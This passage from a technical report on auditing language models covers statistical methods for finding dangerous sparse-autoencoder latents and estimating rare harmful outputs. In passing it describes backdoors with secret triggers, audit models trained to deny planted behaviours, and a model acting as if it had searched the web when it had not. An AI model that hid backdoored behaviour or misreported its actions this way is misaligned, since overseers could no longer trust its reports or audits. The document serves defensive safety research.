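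Random directions are a fairly weak control, because most of them have little to do with anything the model represents. Other latents are a stricter control, and Vetter and colleagues used random ones from their own shortlists. Harmless latents on the same subject would be stricter still. If a latent for ordinary memory management causes as many buffer overflows as the one for unsafe code, "unsafe code" is probably the wrong description of what the steering did.

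### Twelve million tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many points in the brain that some passed the statistical test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Some components of the model's activations correlated, at the usual 0.05 significance level, with whether a film review was positive.

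If a team tested all 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary at that level, and none had any effect, about 600,000 would pass anyway. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

With this threshold of about 4 in a billion, the chance of even one false find is at most 5%, but a measured effect must be about 5.8 standard errors above zero instead of 1.6. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the team would need about seven times as many test cases.

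The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false finds instead of trying to avoid them all. The team sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then accepts that latent and all those before it. $q$ is the maximum share of false finds allowed. If $q$ is 10% and 1,200 latents pass, the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, which is 2,400 times looser than Bonferroni. About 120 of the 1,200 would be false, which may be acceptable for a shortlist that experts will check.

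Neither method makes it practical to test the whole dictionary against random directions, because the smallest possible p-value depends on how many random directions the team uses:

| Latents tested | Bonferroni threshold | Random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 4.2 in a billion | 240 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 199 |

In practice, researchers can first narrow the dictionary to a few candidates, using attribution or any of the earlier search methods, and run the strict test only on those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from its requirements.

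Even after correction for the number of tests, an effect can be far too large to be due to chance and still be no larger than the same analysis would find in a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends repeating the analysis on such a network, or with shuffled labels.

### Confirmation on new prompts

Narrowing down the candidate latents helps only if the team uses different prompts for the final test. Suppose it steers with 1,000 latents that have no effect, and measures the change in misbehaviour for each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The latent with the largest measured increase will typically appear to raise misbehaviour by about 16 points, by chance alone. This apparent effect will persist if the team retests on the same prompts, but should fall to around zero on new ones.

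A team should set some prompts aside before the search begins. It can use the rest to choose the latent, its label, the steering strength and the measure of success, then run the test once on the held-out prompts. Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard to trained directions. They criticise Makelov and colleagues for training and testing a direction on the same single pair of facts, since many directions could make a model repeat one known answer.

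The new prompts should also differ from the old ones in more than wording. In the Safe-SAIL study, latents for sexual exploitation fired on the English request but barely fired on the Hindi one. A latent that passes only on English chat prompts may have no role in the same behaviour in other languages or formats.

### Too few cases

Rare features make all of this harder, because an ablation needs occasions on which the latent fires naturally and the behaviour follows. On each occasion, the team ablates the latent and checks whether the behaviour becomes less likely. If the latent had no real effect, each result would be like a coin toss, so $n$ successes in a row would have a probability of $1/2^n$. Passing the threshold for 12 million latents takes 28 successes in a row. For a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, that means searching about 280 million tokens. If the latent is one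 of only ten candidates, eight successes are enough, though the team needs further cases to find and label it.

Another model could write more prompts about the danger, but the latents that Tian and colleagues tested sometimes failed to fire on new texts that closely resembled the originals. Steering needs no natural cases, so it is the easiest test to run on a rare latent, but its strength is hard to set. If researchers have seen a latent fire only a few times, they know little about its true maximum, so five times the observed maximum might be within its normal range or far outside it.

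The latent may also represent the feature poorly. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three recovered 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common, yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. If autoencoders trained on language models behave the same way, a latent that seems to represent a rare dangerous feature may mix that feature with others, and steering with the latent would test the mixture.

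A team with only one real transcript of the misbehaviour can still test whether the latent contributed to it. Starting just before the model misbehaved, the team can generate 200 continuations with the latent intact and 200 with it ablated. If the model misbehaves in 40 of the first set and 4 of the second, the latent almost certainly contributed to the misbehaviour in that conversation. The team would need new cases to find out whether it does so in others.

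## How do the strategies compare in recall and analyst cost?

Even after a latent passes every causal test, the team still needs to know how many dangerous latents it has missed. Nobody knows the total number of dangerous latents in a real dictionary. Statisticians have several ways to estimate such totals for wild animals, hospital patients and legal documents, but most of these methods work poorly when the targets are very rare.

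### Judging a random sample

The simplest check is to judge latents at random. If a share $p$ of all latents is dangerous, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a team judges 3,000 random latents and finds no dangerous ones, it can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In a dictionary with 12 million alive latents, there could still be up to 12,000 dangerous ones. If an earlier search had found 600, its recall could be as low as 5%.

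Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when they search a very large collection for relevant documents. A program ranks the documents, the lawyers read those near the top, and they then read a random sample of the ones the program set aside.

In the earlier invented example, a grader flagged about 121,000 latents, of which 1,140 were dangerous, and missed 60 dangerous ones among the 11.88 million it passed. A random sample of 3,000 passed latents would almost certainly contain none of the 60. But by the rule of three, the grader could still have missed up to about 11,900 dangerous latents, so the team could only claim a recall above 9%, although the true figure is 95%. To show that recall was above 50%, the team would need to judge about 31,000 passed latents and find none dangerous. The test suits lawyers better because relevant documents are usually much more common in their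 collections.

### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with two searches of a dictionary. Suppose one search finds 40 dangerous latents and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the dangerous latents, the total must be 100:

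$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together, the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different latents, so their joint recall is 58%. Because only 12 latents were found by both, the total is uncertain and could range from roughly 65 to 130 by chance alone.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind this estimate. The population must stay the same between the two catches, and no marks may be lost. A dictionary easily meets both assumptions because its latents are fixed and numbered. But the catches must also be independent, and every member must be equally easy to catch. Dangerous latents vary a lot in how easy they are to catch, since some have clear labels and fire often while others have misleading labels or hardly fire.

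Such differences make the lists positively dependent, meaning that a case on one list is more likely to be on the other (*Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data*). According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, positive dependence makes the estimated total too low, so a safety team would overestimate its recall.

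For example, suppose both searches rely on automated labels, and another 200 dangerous latents have harmless labels like "long-form political argument". Neither search can find those, so the counts stay at 40, 30 and 12, and the formula still gives a total of 100. But the true total is 300, so the joint recall is 19%. If both searches are also more likely to find the same well-labelled latents, the overlap might rise to 24. The formula would then give a total of 50 and a recall of 92%.

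The French review recommends using at least three sources, because checking for dependence between sources always takes an extra one. A third search helps only if it doesn't miss the same kinds of features as the others. For example, a team could combine a search of labels with a ranking by attribution, since attribution doesn't use labels. Searches that specialise in different dangers can cause the opposite error. If one finds mostly weapons features and the other mostly fraud features, the small overlap makes the estimated total too large.

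### Counting the dangers seen only once

If many kinds of danger appear only once in a sample, there are probably more kinds still to find. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good–Turing estimate as the fraction of items in a sample that appear exactly once. This fraction approximates the chance that the next item will be something new.

Suppose a team randomly samples 200 transcripts in which a model misbehaved and sorts them by kind of misconduct. If ten kinds appear exactly once, the next transcript has about a 10/200 = 5% chance of showing a new kind. The team would still know little about how many kinds remain, because that 5% could be a single kind or 500 kinds that each account for 0.01% of cases.

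A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts the number of new kinds. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with butterflies that the naturalist Corbet trapped in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. The expected number of new species in another two years of trapping is

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

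A team could use this to decide whether to continue. If its first 500 transcripts showed eight kinds of misconduct once, three kinds twice and one kind three times, another 500 should add about 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 new kinds.

Both formulas assume random draws from the same source. Active search and anomaly detection change what they look for after every judgement, so neither formula applies to the features they find. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) studies a more accurate way to estimate the probabilities of rare items, but a better formula would not correct for a sample that isn't random.

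### Active surveying

Instead of judging random items, a program can choose the ones whose labels would tell it most about the total. Garnett and colleagues call this active surveying. Where active search maximises the number of targets found, active surveying minimises the uncertainty about how many there are:

$$u(\mathcal{D}) = -\operatorname{var}\left[\,|\mathcal{R}| \;\middle|\; \mathcal{D}\right]$$

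Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all targets and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of judged items. In one demonstration, the items were points in a square, and the targets were the points near its corners and centre. Active search selected points in the target regions, while active surveying avoided the corners because judging a point there reveals little about the rest of the square.

They then tested it on 38,079 research papers, of which 2,198 (5.8%) had appeared at one machine learning conference. The program had to estimate that share from 75 judgements. At first it did about as well as random choice, but later it gave the true share a clearly higher probability.

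Dangerous latents in the invented dictionary are nearly 600 times rarer than those papers. The model in this test updates its estimates only for the neighbours of judged items. With 50 neighbours each, 75 judgements would update the estimates for about 3,750 of the 12 million latents and leave the rest at the team's initial estimate. Active surveying would make more sense on the latents a grader has already flagged, nearly 1% of which are dangerous.

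### Planted behaviours

Researchers can avoid these estimates by planting behaviours in a test model, because they then know what there is to find. If they plant ten behaviours and a search finds eight, its recall on those ten is 80%. Such tests are usually small. Kassem and colleagues' method succeeded on all ten of their models, but a method with a true success rate of 74% would also succeed on all ten about one time in 20.

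Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of training, which changes the model in a more concentrated way than months of varied training. Researchers also plant only behaviours they can think of, and they tend to choose ones that appear often enough to confirm that the training worked. Confirming a habit that shows up in one conversation in 10 million would take a very large number of conversations. But the AuditBench researchers trained their models to deny the planted behaviours, which makes those behaviours harder to find than if they had arisen naturally.

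Planted behaviours can also be used to estimate the total number of natural ones, using the capture-recapture method from wildlife surveys. If a search finds eight of ten planted behaviours and 40 natural ones, the estimated number of natural ones is 40/0.8 = 50. But if the search finds natural behaviours at half the rate of planted ones, there are really 100. To gauge this error, researchers could plant behaviours at several levels of rarity, spread them through longer training, and measure how quickly recall falls.

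### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A team can also estimate how often the model will do something dangerous, whichever features are responsible. The most direct way is to imitate normal use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

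Across three releases, the predicted rates correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release, on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

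The method can't measure very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random strings of text. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

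The methods that did best use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common than it is under the original distribution $p$, then weight each result to correct for this:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how far its tail extends. One version splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

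Extrapolation is still interesting for hidden triggers because it doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A backdoor with a secret trigger is similar. But their tests covered only single tokens, while the behaviours that worry safety researchers involve long answers and actions.

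In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed another method that works on activations. It was often more accurate than the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, because it tends to overestimate. A team worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method.

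### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized commercial models. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour, even if this is tiny. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they find that approximately

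$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of prompts rises tenfold. The formula then predicts about $10^{-2.7}$, or one in 460, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and $10^{-1.8}$, or one in 60, for the riskiest in 100,000.

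In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest risk 72% of the time. They underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, which may not be true when people deliberately try to misuse a model.

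### Making harmful answers more common

The chance of a harmful answer to a single prompt can also be very small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

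To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they steer the model to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the steering. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 normally and one in ten with steering. About 50 of 500 steered samples will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a case. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, this matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

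The method can go badly wrong if steering makes some harmful answers rarer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose another harmful answer also has a normal probability of one in 10,000, but steering reduces it to one in a million. It will almost never appear in 500 samples, so the estimate will usually be half the true total. If it appears once, it counts as 100 cases and raises the estimate to 20%.

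*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. For example, the method might keep the 10% of prompts that produce the longest answers, create variations of those, keep the top 10% again, and create variations once more. If 20% of the final variations produce an answer longer than the chosen limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

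The researchers used this method on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. They searched for extremely long answers and, on the open models, endless repetition. Both behaviours vary in degree, so the search can measure its progress, but a backdoor may produce no partial misbehaviour to guide it. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in normal use.

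These methods could help check a search, although none of them identifies the feature behind a rare output. A team could estimate the probability of a harmful output before and after ablating every relevant latent it has found. If the probability falls by only half, either the team has missed part of the cause or other pathways are compensating.

### The cost of labels and judgements

At one minute each, judging 12 million latents would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Language models can do a first reading far more cheaply. EleutherAI, a research group, published these costs per million latents at July 2024 prices:

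| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Write one label per latent | $160 | $3,400 |
| Check each label on five excerpts | $125 | $2,540 |
| Check by predicting activity token by token | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Labelling 12 million latents would therefore cost about $1,900 with the cheaper model and $41,000 with the better one. Checking the labels can cost much more than writing them, though. Five excerpts are a very small test. EleutherAI's full test used 70, which would take 14 times as many requests and cost about $21,000 for the whole dictionary, even with the cheaper model.

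EleutherAI also measured 3.1 seconds per label with an open model on a single graphics processor. Twelve million labels would take about 436 days on one processor, or four to five days on 100.

These labels describe the text on which a latent fires. Paulo and colleagues also tested labels that describe a latent's effect on the output. They steered with the latent, had the model write text, and measured how much that text raised the probability a second model assigned to the label. One latent they found makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description fits the text on which it fires. This scoring gives some causal evidence at the labelling stage, but it requires new text for each latent, so it would make most sense for a shortlist.

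Cheap filters can lower the cost of each find while reducing recall. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a model of protein structure. Without a filter, a language model judged 141 latents for $28.76 and found 17 interpretable ones, at $1.69 per find. A filter based on whether a latent recurs in separately trained dictionaries cut the cost to $2.94, or $0.33 per find, but the search found only nine. The filter requires extra dictionaries, and training them would probably cost more than the filter saved at this scale. It would be a poor choice for finding rare dangerous features, because the rarest latents are the least likely to recur.

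The analyst time needed for a full investigation is harder to estimate. With AuditBench's best tool, an agent succeeded in 58% of runs and made ten guesses in each. Someone who checked every guess would check about 17 per successful run, compared with 28 when the agent could only chat with the model. If each check took ten minutes, each success would take nearly three hours of checking with the best tool and almost five with chat alone.

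### The strategies side by side

In this table, L marks something measured on language models, E something measured on other data, and I an inference.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it finds first | What it misses | Cost per find | Ease of causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare category detection | Members of a rare class lie close together (E) | Small, dense groups of latents, mostly harmless (I) | Dangers with only one latent (I) | About 250 labels to reach a class of 24 among 1.4 million items (E) | Easy, because each find is a latent (I) |
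| Active search | A clear target and usually an example (E) | Items similar to known targets (E) | Dangers unlike the examples (I) | About 1.7 labels (E) | Easy, because each find is a latent (I) |
| Active anomaly detection | Dangerous latents have unusual measurements (I) | Artefacts, until the analyst's labels push them down (E) | Dangerous latents with ordinary measurements (I) | 1.2 to 5 labels with the better tools, for fairly common targets (E) | Easy for latents, harder for whole activations (I) |
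| Searching with prompts | Someone can name the danger (L) | Latents that fire strongly on the chosen prompts (L) | Dangers nobody names, and latents that fail to fire (L) | About 1.3 labels per relevant latent in one search (L) | Easy, because the prompts provide test cases (L) |
| Model diffing | A clean earlier model (L) | Widespread changes in activity (L) | Dangers present in both models (I) | 25 to 32 labels (L) | Easy, because steering can be tried in both models (L) |
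| Human or AI investigators | The behaviour, or a sign of it, appears during the investigation (L) | Behaviours that show up in varied prompts (L) | Behaviours the model hides during tests (I) | About 17 guesses with AuditBench's best tool (L) | Harder, because a find may be a behaviour with no known latent (I) |

The model diffing figures come from two studies. In OpenAI's study, four of the ten latents with the strongest effects were among the first 100 in the ranking. In four shortlists of 200, Vetter and colleagues found 25 latents that caused misalignment. Both teams used models they had deliberately made misaligned, so a search of a commercial model would probably take more analyst work per latent found.

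The figures for active search and anomaly detection look much better partly because their targets were more common. Between 0.2% and 1.5% of the compounds in the drug pools were active, while only 0.01% of the latents in the invented dictionary were targets. The prompt search also seems to take little analyst effort, but its figure counts any latent relevant to the question, and most of those it found were harmless. This column is therefore not a sound basis for ranking the six strategies.

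### Dividing 1,000 judgements

The following plan is illustrative, and all its success rates are assumed. The team is searching the invented dictionary, in which 1,200 of the 12 million latents are dangerous. The team has a clean earlier model, a list of ten named dangers, and the 121,000 latents that a cheap grader flagged.

| Order | Use | Judgements | Assumed judgements per find | Expected finds |
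|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidates from test models with planted behaviours | 100 | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | Prompt searches for the ten named dangers | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | Top of the model diffing ranking | 200 | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | AI investigators' guesses | 150 | 17 | 9 |
| 5 | Active search of the flagged latents, rewarding variety | 350 | 5 | 70 |
| 6 | Anomaly search of the unflagged latents | 50 | 50 | 1 |
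| | Total | 1,000 | | 138 |

The team starts with the planted behaviours so that it can catch a broken tool before relying on it. For ten behaviours, the team could read the top five candidates from each of two strategies. The next three steps supply known dangers for active search to start from. An investigator's guess describes a behaviour, so the team would also have to run prompts to find a latent for it.

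Active search gets the largest share because it can build on all the earlier finds, but it is also the riskiest strategy. About one flagged latent in 106 is dangerous, so finding one in every five judgements requires doing about 21 times better than random choice. Active search beat random choice by more than that in drug discovery, but nobody has shown it can do this on latents. If it did no better than chance, 350 judgements would find about three dangerous latents instead of 70, and the total found would fall to 71.

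The anomaly search will probably find very little, but it gets 50 judgements because it is the only step that can examine latents the grader passed and doesn't need a named danger, an earlier model or an investigator's guess to do so.

The plan includes no random sample of the dictionary. A random sample that used all 1,000 judgements would be expected to find only 0.1 dangerous latents. If it found none, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of 36,000 dangerous latents in the dictionary.

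Even if all the assumed rates are right and no two steps find the same latent, 138 finds are only 11.5% of the 1,200. Recall would be higher if the team counted dangers instead of latents. At one minute each, the judgements would take about 17 hours. Deciding whether a latent is dangerous probably takes closer to ten minutes, which would make the judgements a month's work for one person. The team should therefore review the plan along the way. For example, if active search turns up no new kind of danger in 100 judgements in a row, the team could give the rest of that budget to the investigators.
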